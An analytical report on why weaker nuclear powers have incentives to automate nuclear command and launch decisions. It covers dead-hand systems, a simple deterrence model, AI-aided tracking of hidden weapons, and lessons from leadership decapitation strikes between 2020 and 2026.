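# Weaker nuclear powers' incentives to automate nuclear command and launch decisions

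## How a nuclear launch is ordered and which steps a machine can take over

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Computers have been part of nuclear command since the late 1950s, mostly to detect attacks and carry messages, while political leaders have normally kept the decision to launch. A state that doubts whether its leaders or weapons would survive a first strike has a reason to automate more of this work, even with machines it knows to be unreliable. This reason is strongest for weaker nuclear powers, meaning those that have weaker conventional forces than their main rival, are diplomatically isolated, or are unsure that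 their arsenal would survive a first strike.

### Retaliation and the threats to it

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) attributes the relative peace between nuclear states in the twentieth century partly to each side's ability to do unacceptable damage even after being struck first. An attacker can try to avoid that damage by targeting the weapons or the people who command them. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system. A decapitation strike aims to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation. It particularly appeals to an attacker who cannot find every missile, because the missiles that survive do no harm if their crews never receive a launch order.

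Governments can address this with little automation by hiding weapons at sea or planning to launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning. Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, explains in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that this allows the country to respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. He thinks the practice is fraught and would rather the country plan for a delayed response.

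Another answer is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. Britain has something close to it. Each new prime minister writes a letter for every missile submarine, kept in a safe on board, that tells the commander what to do if contact with the government ends.

Once someone has switched it on, an automated launch system can send a launch order with no further human decision. A dead-hand system releases retaliation, or the authority for it, when it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. "Dead hand" describes what triggers the system, not whether a person must still decide to launch, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A dead hand that alerts officers in a bunker and gives them authority to fire is not an automated launch system, because the officers could still refuse.

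### From the sensor to the warhead

Most of what outsiders know about the launch chain concerns the United States, so this section uses the American chain as its example, though a small nuclear state may have a much simpler one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that command arrangements are opaque and differ considerably between states; the Chinese term for them refers mainly to software, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American arrangement includes 250 separate ground, air and space systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design.

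The chain starts with sensing, and machines took over most of this step early. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. At about the same time, the SAGE system used one of the first computer networks to connect warning systems to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the American mainland in under thirty minutes, which the new radars could not detect. Radars built to detect missiles followed in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s. Today, according to Cortino and Murphy, infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. People maintain the equipment and watch the screens.

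Next, somebody has to judge whether the signal means an attack. Software can compare readings from different sensors and work out where an object is heading, but officers have normally judged whether the signal is real. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He could overrule the system because the procedure put a person between the satellite and the general staff.

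This is also the step where states and analysts see the most use for newer software. Su and colleagues find that discussion of AI in nuclear command has centred on warning of attack, targeting, and sifting data for decision-makers. All three uses leave a human in place, at least on paper, but that person may add little. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous.

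States guard the launch decision more closely than any other step. In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. Military advisers may advise the president, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control, they must then transmit and implement the order. Officers prepare the plans beforehand, so a president short of time would mostly choose among existing options. A missile takes less than half an hour to arrive, and detection, assessment and transmission use up part of that time. Shanahan writes that launch on warning may leave only minutes to decide, though in other scenarios leaders could deliberate for days or weeks.

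Several governments have promised to leave this step to humans. American policy since 2022 has required a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. The online encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that a senior defence official repeated the commitment to *The Washington Post* in February 2026. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear states to these policy statements. Su and colleagues add that states have not said which actions "human control" covers.

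Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Yet he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command will use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Both statements can be true if software that helps prepare a decision counts as outside the formal procedure, but that distinction is too weak to rely on heavily.

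Once a leader has decided to launch, the order must reach the forces with codes that prove its origin. In the American system, the operations centre of Strategic Command in Nebraska sends coded orders, called Emergency Action Messages, to missile silos, bombers and submarines, with command aircraft as a backup. Machines have long handled most of this transmission. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a human had to start the American message system, which then automated the order and its delivery to dispersed commanders. From 1961 the United States also developed a rocket-borne transmitter to broadcast launch codes if the leadership could no longer send its orders through ordinary channels. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system also relied on a missile that carried a message instead of a warhead.

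The last step is delivery. A ballistic missile steers itself to its target and nobody can call it back, so in that sense the final half hour has always been automatic. People normally still carry out the launch order in silos and submarines, and a bomber's crew can turn back after take-off. An uncrewed nuclear bomber or submarine would remove those people. The American air force considered whether its B-21 bomber should be uncrewed, and in 2016 Robin Rand, then the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles, said he planned on a crewed aircraft and liked having a "man in the loop". Russia, by contrast, is pursuing an uncrewed weapon in Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo whose readiness is in dispute.

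### Machines that advise, machines that pass on authority, machines that launch

"Automation" in nuclear command can therefore mean very different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. The useful questions about any system are at which step a human makes the last decision and what that person could know at the time.

A machine that only advises leaves the final decision to the leader. Warning software may report an attack with high confidence and the leader may still disbelieve it, so the risk lies in how people treat the advice.

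A machine that passes launch authority to a person moves the last decision down the hierarchy. Perimeter seems to have worked this way. In most of the accounts that Horowitz draws on, it would detect a nuclear attack, notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and launch the communication rockets. Leaving the final decision to a person is a real safeguard, but it is weaker than it sounds, because that person would be relying on the machine's signal that the leaders were gone, probably with no way to check it, and after a lifetime of training to obey such orders.

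When a machine can launch on its own, the last human decision is to switch the system on, and whoever makes it cannot know what the sensors will later report. This weakens any promise of human control, because a government could truthfully say that a human had decided when the leader had only switched the system on a week earlier. Cortino and Murphy define "autonomous" command and control as a system that will execute operations without human input, and they observe that states have developed few norms about it.

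The risk of a mistaken launch depends on the trigger as well as the human role. A system tied to launch on warning could fire because of a sensor fault alone. A dead-hand system waits until it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital, so a false radar track should not be enough to set it off. It is safer in that respect, but the country must absorb a first strike before the system responds, and it could still launch by mistake if the detectors and communications failed together.

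### The always/never dilemma

All of these arrangements face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. A state wants its nuclear weapons *always* to work when the proper authority orders their use, and *never* to go off otherwise. Specialists call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control. In a statement reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon says the command system must both ensure authorised use and secure the weapons against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised access.

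Preventing unauthorized use conflicts with ensuring that retaliation remains possible. Suppose a warhead has an electronic lock and only the head of state can release the code. Neither a thief nor a rebellious colonel can use the weapon, but if a decapitation strike kills the head of state before the code goes out, a loyal crew cannot use it either. Giving the crew the code in advance would let them retaliate after the leader's death, but it could also let a rebellious colonel start a war on his own. Britain accepts a similar risk on its submarines, whose missiles have no such lock, and relies on the discipline of the crews.

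States can also tighten or loosen control of their weapons as circumstances change. Pakistan appears to keep warheads partly disassembled in peacetime and to plan to hand them over quickly to field commanders early in a crisis. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Vipin Narang argues that some regional nuclear powers cannot risk their force failing if the worst happens, and that this may lead them to vary their controls as a conflict unfolds. Loosening controls in a crisis is risky because it weakens safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launch when misunderstandings are most likely.

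A leader who installs a dead-hand system can expect retaliation after his own death without trusting a large number of officers with launch authority in advance. But the "never" side of the problem remains. Avoiding a mistaken launch now depends on whether the sensors, the communications and the conditions that engineers wrote years earlier can distinguish a real decapitation from an earthquake, a power cut or some combination that nobody thought of. Horowitz and colleagues call automation brittle because it often lacks the flexibility that people have to read an event in its broader context.

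How an automated system fails depends partly on the kind of software it uses. Rule-based automation is software or hardware that follows conditions written by its designers, and Horowitz and colleagues find it in nuclear operations over several decades. Machine learning is software whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written out as rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text. The Soviet warning system of 1983 and Perimeter were both rule-based, so the incentive to automate and the danger of doing so both predate modern AI.

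### Three ways for a nuclear power to be weaker

Weakness here is relative to a particular rival, and the three conditions that produce it do not always come together.

Conventional inferiority means that a state expects to lose a non-nuclear war against its main opponent. Pakistan is in this position towards India, and North Korea towards the United States and South Korea. Horowitz also includes Russia because of its perceived inferiority to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. France was in a similar position towards the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Even if an inferior state's nuclear weapons are perfectly safe, it may need to threaten their use sooner, with enemy forces already overrunning its territory or cutting its communications.

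A vulnerable arsenal is one that an enemy might destroy, or cut off from its commanders, in a first strike. An arsenal is more vulnerable if it is small or if the country's territory is small and has few places to hide weapons. North Korea is the clearest case and Pakistan is a strong one. Horowitz names both as states that might see themselves as highly vulnerable and so be more tempted to automate. For decades, China had a small force that the United States might have hoped to destroy. Russia fits much less well because it has thousands of warheads, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers. It has more reason to fear decapitation than the loss of its whole arsenal.

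Isolation, meaning having few or no powerful friends, is a political condition that probably affects the incentive to automate only indirectly. An isolated state has no patron whose weapons might deter an attack, and it may have nobody to share warning data or carry messages to the other side in a crisis. North Korea, under United Nations sanctions since 2006, comes closest, although its 2024 treaty with Russia has made it less isolated. Russia has been cut off from the West since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 but keeps close ties with China. Pakistan is not isolated, because it has China's support. By this measure, North Korea is the only state that meets all three conditions.

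The history of human delegation only partly supports the idea that each condition pushes a state towards looser or more automatic control. China and India both faced nuclear-armed rivals, yet for most of their nuclear history they kept warheads apart from missiles, under tight political control. South Africa was isolated when it had its six bombs, and it stored each in two halves in separate vaults. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced a stronger conventional army, and all three seem to have let commanders have usable weapons in peacetime or early in a crisis. But Britain has left usable weapons with its forces throughout its nuclear history, even after the Soviet Union collapsed, so a stronger enemy army cannot be the whole explanation. The sample is tiny, and much of the evidence is secret or inferred. Delegating to officers also differs from delegating to software, especially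 for a ruler who distrusts his officers. Horowitz expects states' confidence in their second strike to decide how far they automate, but he acknowledges that this is an empirical question and the evidence is not yet available.

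## Why fear of losing the ability to retaliate makes automation attractive

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that automation looks more attractive to a state the more it fears that an enemy could strike first and escape retaliation. Such a state may accept the risk of accidents to deter an attack, whereas a state that is sure it can retaliate would take on the same risk but gain little from a faster or more automatic response.

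They expected a fearful state to automate several parts of its nuclear system, though not necessarily all at once. It might automate early warning to gain time, deploy uncrewed bombers or submarines that can patrol longer than crewed ones, let software choose some targets, or make the launch procedure more automatic.

The same fear affects how sensitive a state makes its warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. Missing the start of an attack is more dangerous for a state that would lose its missiles on the ground than for one with submarines safely at sea, which could still retaliate later. Horowitz and colleagues cite the analyst Lora Saalman, who wrote in 2018 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a surprise attack, while American officials worried more about false alarms. This fits the theory, since China had a much smaller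 force, but it is evidence of what officials worried about, not of what China built.

Horowitz repeated the claim in 2026, naming North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate, with the condition that other things are equal. They may not be, since the type of regime, beliefs about accidents and the pace of technical progress could also matter. The evidence that could settle the question is still missing, so for now the claim rests mostly on reasoning.

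### A simple model of the choice

A small model makes that logic explicit. The numbers are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to attack. It would gain *G* from the attack, it would suffer damage *D* if the victim retaliated, and it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. It attacks if

*G* > *p* × *D*

If the rival would gain 50 from attacking and suffer damage of 100 from retaliation, it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 0.5. We can use this threshold to compare a strong state and a weak one, each with and without automation.

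| | Chance of retaliation | Damage the rival expects | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state, not automated | 0.95 | 95 | No |
| Strong state, automated | 0.99 | 99 | No |
| Weak state, not automated | 0.30 | 30 | Yes |
| Weak state, automated | 0.80 | 80 | No |

Automation lets a weak state deter an attack that its vulnerability would otherwise invite. A strong state already deters its rival, so automation would only add a risk of starting a war by mistake.

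How much the weak state would pay for this depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack that automation would deter, and *m* the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that automation would add. The state is better off automating if

*a* × (its loss from the attack) > *m* × (its loss from a mistaken launch)

If a state puts the yearly chance of an attack, *a*, at 2% and counts an attack and a mistaken launch as equally bad, it will tolerate up to a 2% chance of mistaken launch each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken launch within thirty years is about 45%. The state accepts this risk only because it thinks an attack is just as likely.

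A lot depends on whether the two disasters are equally bad. Most of the population would survive a conventional strike on the leadership, whereas a mistaken launch could lead to nuclear strikes on the state's cities. If the state considers a mistaken launch twice as bad as the attack, it will tolerate only a 1% chance of one each year. But a ruler who cares mainly about his own survival might well consider them equally bad, because he would expect to die either way.

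The state's calculation leaves out harm to other countries. Suppose that any nuclear launch, deliberate or mistaken, does four times as much harm abroad as the launching state suffers at home. A mistaken launch then causes 1 unit of harm at home and 4 abroad, or 5 in total. The attack that automation would deter causes 1 unit at home and an average of 1.2 abroad, because the state would still manage to retaliate 30% of the time without automation, so the total is 2.2. If the state counted everyone's losses, it would automate only if doing so raised the annual risk of a mistaken launch by less than 0.88 percentage points (2% × 2.2 ÷ 5). If the increase is between 0.88 and 2 points, automating benefits the state but leaves the world as a whole worse off.

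If the rival learns that its enemy's machines could fire by mistake in any given year, it has more to gain from destroying them first. If this raised its gain from 50 to 85, a 0.80 chance of retaliation would no longer deter it.

A leader also has to rely on an estimate of the accident rate, which may be far from the true rate. Horowitz suggests that people often overrate a technology when it is new, distrust it after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. A leader who adopts the technology early might install a system that he expects to misfire once in a thousand years but that actually misfires once in thirty.

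### Which weaknesses automation can repair

The weak state's 0.30 chance of retaliating could reflect too few weapons surviving the first strike, or a launch order that fails to reach the survivors. If weapon survival and delivery of the order are independent, the chance of retaliation is the chance that enough weapons survive multiplied by the chance that the order gets through.

Suppose the weapons have a 0.85 chance of surviving, but a decapitation strike would leave only a 0.35 chance of anyone sending a launch order. The chance of retaliation is then about 0.30 (0.85 × 0.35). A dead-hand system that raised the chance of an order to 0.94 would raise the chance of retaliation to 0.80, enough to deter.

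If the figures are reversed, so that the weapons have only a 0.35 chance of surviving, a dead hand adds almost nothing to deterrence. Even if the launch order is certain to get through, the chance of retaliation is still only 0.35, and the rival still attacks. This state could deter only by launching before the enemy's missiles arrive. It would have to automate launch on warning, and any sensor fault could then trigger a mistaken launch.

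The incentive to automate is therefore greatest for a state that needs automation to make its retaliation likely enough to deter its rival, and does not simply grow as confidence in retaliation falls. Leaders do not know exactly how likely is enough, so even a fairly secure state has some reason to want a margin. But fear of decapitation and fear of counterforce lead to different automated systems, and the one designed for counterforce is more dangerous.

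Conventional war could increase both fears. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if AI lets one side fight much faster, the other may worry about losing before it can decide anything, and may loosen or automate its launch procedures in response. They add that AI could also reduce this pressure. Much of the technology is commercial and spreads quickly, so weaker states might use it to improve their conventional defenses.

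### Whether leaders would give up the decision

In the model, the only drawback of automation is the risk of mistaken launches. Leaders may also dislike losing control. Horowitz cites this as a reason to doubt the gloomier forecasts, drawing on Dan Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025), a book on how states avoid the wrong wars, for the view that leaders try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. He adds that armed forces want weapons that work, and that software with large safety flaws does not work. He therefore thinks that even forces that feel at risk of decapitation are less likely to fully automate their warning systems than the theory suggests.

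AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that no government is ever likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine. On this view, politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats would be even less willing to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. In the United States, the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and a politician who proposed otherwise could expect a public outcry.

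The commentary also argues that there is little military need to automate nuclear launch decisions. Armed forces want AI to find moving targets in a fast conventional war, but nuclear targets are large and planners usually choose them in advance. Enemies can still fool AI systems by manipulating their input data, and there has been no nuclear war to provide training data.

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes workshops that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held with senior people from governments and militaries. Oliver Guest, who wrote these informal notes in 2022 and edited them in 2023, got the impression from the workshop records that participants thought it would be crazy to build a system that automates nuclear launch decisions. He warns that the discussions were anonymous and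 that participants may have had an incentive to lie.

These are good reasons to expect a secure state to keep the launch decision in human hands, but much weaker reasons to expect the same of an insecure one. AI Frontiers draws its evidence mostly from the United States and China, and Horowitz would predict that secure states refuse to automate. The lack of training data is an obstacle to machine learning but not to a rule-based trigger. A weak state would also want the machine to make sure that a launch order went out, not to find targets.

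The argument from self-confidence also applies less once the leader is dead. A dead hand is supposed to act only when the leader can no longer decide, so he gives up little while he is alive and in touch with his forces. But he might survive, lose contact and be unable to stop the retaliation, or he might die and leave a successor who would have preferred to negotiate.

The Soviet Union feared decapitation enough to develop Perimeter, but most accounts say the system left the last step of a launch to people. The case therefore gives some support both to the view that this fear encourages automation and to the claim that no government will delegate the launch decision to a machine. That claim seems too strong if it covers a machine that passes authority to a junior officer, and more plausible if it covers only a launch with no human decision at all. A dictator might also trust a machine more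 or less than his own officers, which could make automation more or less attractive to him.

### Other ways to secure retaliation

Even a leader willing to automate launch decisions may have a better way to spend the money. Anything that makes retaliation more likely can deter an attack, so a sensible state would look for the option that adds the least risk of a mistaken launch for its cost.

A weaker nuclear state can protect its weapons by putting missiles on trucks or trains, sending submarines to sea, building decoys, or building more warheads and launchers. If each missile has an independent 5% chance of surviving a first strike, ten missiles give a 40% chance that at least one survives, and twenty give 64%. If one missile is enough to do unacceptable damage, doubling the arsenal takes the state past the 50% chance it needs without changing who makes the launch decision. Horowitz notes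 that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, and that this could matter for arms control. A treaty that capped a weak state's missiles might push it towards automation.

To protect the launch order, a weaker nuclear power can copy what stronger states do. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, lists mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, letters of last resort for submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight to stay up longer. He had the United States in mind, but a poorer country could also afford a few command vehicles and sealed letters. Some automation belongs on this list too. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if satellites failed, which would help an order get through without changing who gives it.

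Uncrewed nuclear patrols might appeal to a state with few weapons, because an aircraft without a crew can stay up longer. Horowitz and colleagues mention an uncrewed flight of 80 hours, twice the longest mission they give for American B-2 crews. But nobody would be on board to disable the weapon or make a judgement if something went wrong. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, and the same accident with a nuclear weapon on board would have been far worse.

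A state may automate even when it has safer options, and China seems to have chosen both more weapons and more automation. It has enlarged its arsenal since Saalman described its officials' fears, to about 600 warheads according to AI Frontiers. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2019 it was also investing heavily in AI to help its troops recognise a disarming attack sooner.

Submarines and mobile missiles are safer than automation, but they are expensive and take years to build, probably much longer than sensors and a communication link. They also require a ruler to give officers more control over nuclear weapons. The crew of a truck-mounted missile has a usable weapon in its hands, and a submarine commander who is out of contact needs some authority to fire. A ruler who fears his own officers may prefer to trust a machine. States that are poor, small or suspicious of their own armies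 may therefore be the least able to use these alternatives, even though they need them most.

### Hidden missiles and submarines under AI-aided surveillance

Mobile missiles and submarines protect a state only while its enemy cannot find them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that nuclear arsenals were getting easier to destroy because weapons were becoming more accurate and arsenals easier to find. As Rethink Priorities recalls it, their argument concerned an American attack on North Korea, and they thought other countries' weapons would be much harder to eliminate.

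AI could help the attacker track mobile launchers and submarines. Drones could watch launchers for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow a launcher in near real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme that sought to train software to track better than people can.

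Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would make a disarming strike possible. They object that Lieber and Press assume sensors that work without interference, with satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes. That assumption might hold in a surprise attack in peacetime, but in a war the defender would be hiding launchers, jamming sensors and laying out decoys. A launcher can also move while the report of its position travels to a commander and a weapon flies towards it. The attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at nearly the same time, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

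Submarines are even harder to find and destroy. An attacker has to detect an object, confirm that it is a missile submarine, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones run on batteries and have short-range sensors, so searching even a small patch of ocean would take a great many of them. Messages travel slowly and not very far under water, and an enemy can jam the relays on the surface. Narrow passages would make the search easier, but only British and Chinese submarines have to use them to reach their main targets, and China can hit the same targets with land-based missiles.

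Rethink Priorities objects that the United States could supposedly follow Russian submarines out of their bases for much of the Cold War, yet this did not lead to nuclear strikes. Missiles in silos do not depend on hiding, though relying on them pushes a state towards launch on warning.

These objections are persuasive for Russia, which can hide weapons in its forests and oceans, but less so for a small country with few launchers, few suitable roads and weak air defences. An attacker there has less ground to watch and fewer targets to hit at once, so hiding weapons may be hardest for the states that most need to.

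The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some recent evidence of how well an attacker can find hidden weapons, although Iran had no nuclear ones. AI Frontiers describes American drones loitering to catch hidden missiles and drones before Iranian crews could fire them. American forces used AI in their targeting and struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But the hunt went on for months, so the opening strikes must have missed some weapons, and an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would not have that long to find the rest.

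Horowitz still calls the outcome unclear, and thinks the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts assume. But technical progress may not determine whether leaders want to automate, because those who wrongly believe that an enemy can track their missiles have the same reason to do so as those who are right. Rethink Priorities warns that research which spreads this belief could do harm.

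### The American dead-hand proposal

Stronger nuclear powers have some of the same incentive. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack, choose from responses the president had approved in advance, and order the one it chose. They noted that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

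They feared that fast missiles, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect, could destroy the American command system before anyone responded. A missile fired from a submarine takes about 15 minutes to arrive, half as long as one fired from land, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six, according to an engineer they quote.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered alternatives to automation. The United States could build a force able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but this would radically change a modernisation plan estimated to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its rivals, leaving them equally short of time, and hope they would then negotiate. They admitted that AI was no panacea and wrote that their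 main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose.

O'Brien replied that the threat had hardly changed. He argued that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, so it gives leaders more time, and that submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. He also doubted that software could work out what was happening once an enemy had fed it false data and begun to destroy its sensors.

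AI Frontiers takes the opposite view of glide vehicles, arguing that they cut decision time to less than ten minutes because they manoeuvre around sensors and get close before anyone detects them. Which view is right probably depends on the defender's sensors. A country whose satellites detect the launch has the whole flight to react, while one that relies on ground radar may get only the last few minutes. A weaker nuclear power is more likely than the United States to be in the second position.

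*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for nuclear automation by quoting the American proposal and giving the more modest argument that AI could make early warning more accurate. But the United States belongs in the top rows of the table above. It always has missile submarines at sea, as O'Brien points out, so it could retaliate even if an attack came without warning. Automation might save some land-based missiles and spare the country a period of confusion, but it would add little to deterrence. Lowther and McGiffin show that analysts in a very strong state can come to fear for its second strike and propose automation. They were not speaking for the government, whose policy is to keep a human in the loop.

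## Killings and captures of leaders since 2020 and what they teach other leaders

The model above uses an assumed value for a weak state's chance of getting a launch order out after a decapitation strike. Since 2020 the United States and Israel have killed or captured enough leaders to give some idea of how well an organisation can strike back after losing its leader.

### Four cases before Khamenei

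In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with armed groups abroad. American intelligence had followed his flight from Damascus, and the missiles hit his car minutes after it left Baghdad airport. Iran named his deputy as successor within a day and fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq five days after the killing. This did little to test whether Iran could respond after losing its top leaders, since the supreme leader and the rest of the state were untouched. But a few hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. According to Iran, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

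In September 2024, Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement allied to Iran. Israel had tracked him for months before dropping dozens of heavy bombs on his underground headquarters in Beirut. His likely successor died in another strike within a week, and Hezbollah took a month to name a new leader. It kept firing rockets until a ceasefire in November, but never in the huge barrages Israel had feared. Israel had also killed many of its field commanders and set off explosives hidden in its pagers, so it is hard to say how much of Hezbollah's weakness came from losing Nasrallah.

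Israel began its twelve-day war with Iran on 13 June 2025 by killing the chief of the armed forces and several heads of the Revolutionary Guards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes intelligence so precise that Israel redirected missiles in flight. When Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' missile force, moved from an office to a nearby apartment, Israel shifted the strike there. These deaths delayed Iran's first retaliation only briefly. Six days into the war, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025), Iran was still launching missiles and had appointed a new commander of the Guards' ground forces.

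On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas after months of studying his routine. The government survived under his vice-president, who dealt with Washington instead of retaliating. This may be the most troubling of the cases for a dictator who relies on deterrence, because an attacker that expects the successors to settle has less to fear from removing the ruler, however well he has hidden his missiles.

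### How the attackers found Khamenei

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader for more than three decades, died in the opening strike of the American and Israeli war on 28 February 2026. According to the Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), the CIA had tracked him for months and learned that senior officials would meet at his compound in central Tehran that morning and that he would be there. The two governments had planned to attack at night but switched to daylight to strike while he was at the compound. Missiles hit it two hours and five minutes after the Israeli jets took off.

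Israel spent years preparing for the killings. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had recruited insiders, hacked street cameras and payment systems, and broken into databases listing the fallback sites where Iran's leaders would shelter. Iran had routed its communications through central hubs so that it could cut its citizens off, and messages from the leaders' guards and relatives passed through the same hubs. A classified AI platform searched the collected data for clues to the leaders' locations. By late March, Israel claimed to have killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials.

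Khamenei also made himself easier to kill. He had bunkers beneath the compound, but he and his advisers met above ground after the United States had completed its largest military build-up in the region in two decades. Some Iranians and outside experts think he expected to die a martyr. The strike is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen to a ruler who is determined to stay hidden.

### Who ordered Iran's retaliation

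Iran quickly fired back at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states it had mostly spared in June. The Irish Times' *Iran executes Khamenei's plan to spread regional war* (2026) quotes a regime insider as saying that, after the June war, Khamenei and his commanders had drawn up a detailed plan that included strikes on energy facilities and disruption of air travel. The insider said that command had come from high up in June, but that this time the forces on the ground already knew what to do.

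Other evidence also indicates that much of the authority had moved down the ranks before the attack. The Guards had worked on the idea, known as "mosaic defence", for nearly twenty years, after watching Iraq's centralised army collapse in 2003. The Soufan Center (2026) describes a structure of 31 separate commands. Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks because they expected a decapitation strike, and a deputy defence minister said that every commander had named successors three ranks deep. Khamenei had also reportedly chosen the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, as a de facto deputy to command the armed forces if the United States attacked.

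It is much less clear how far local commanders acted alone once the war began. After a drone attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 March that the attack "was not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. A week later President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours. The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quotes him as saying that the forces had lost their commanders and "acted on their own authority". Missiles and drones were still flying towards Gulf states as he spoke. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) took this as a sign that the political leadership did not fully control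 the armed forces.

Both men had a reason to disown the attacks, since they wanted to keep the neighbours out of the war. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group hostile to the regime, points out that Iran hit four Gulf states within hours, which looks more like a central plan than officers improvising. The insider's account fits this, since he insisted that units were still in "total co-ordination with the command centre". The Guards also had a new head, Ahmad Vahidi, almost at once.

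Just Security goes further and states that each of the 31 provincial commands had advance authority to launch. That may be true of drones and shorter-range weapons, but Iran's longer-range ballistic missiles belong to the Guards' aerospace force, so delegating authority to provincial commanders would not by itself explain the barrages against Israel. Iran's forces most likely relied largely on a plan and standing orders in the first days, and new commanders then regained some control over the campaign. Crews still needed working equipment to carry out standing orders. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026), thought missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, because the enemy would intercept radio and mobile phone communications.

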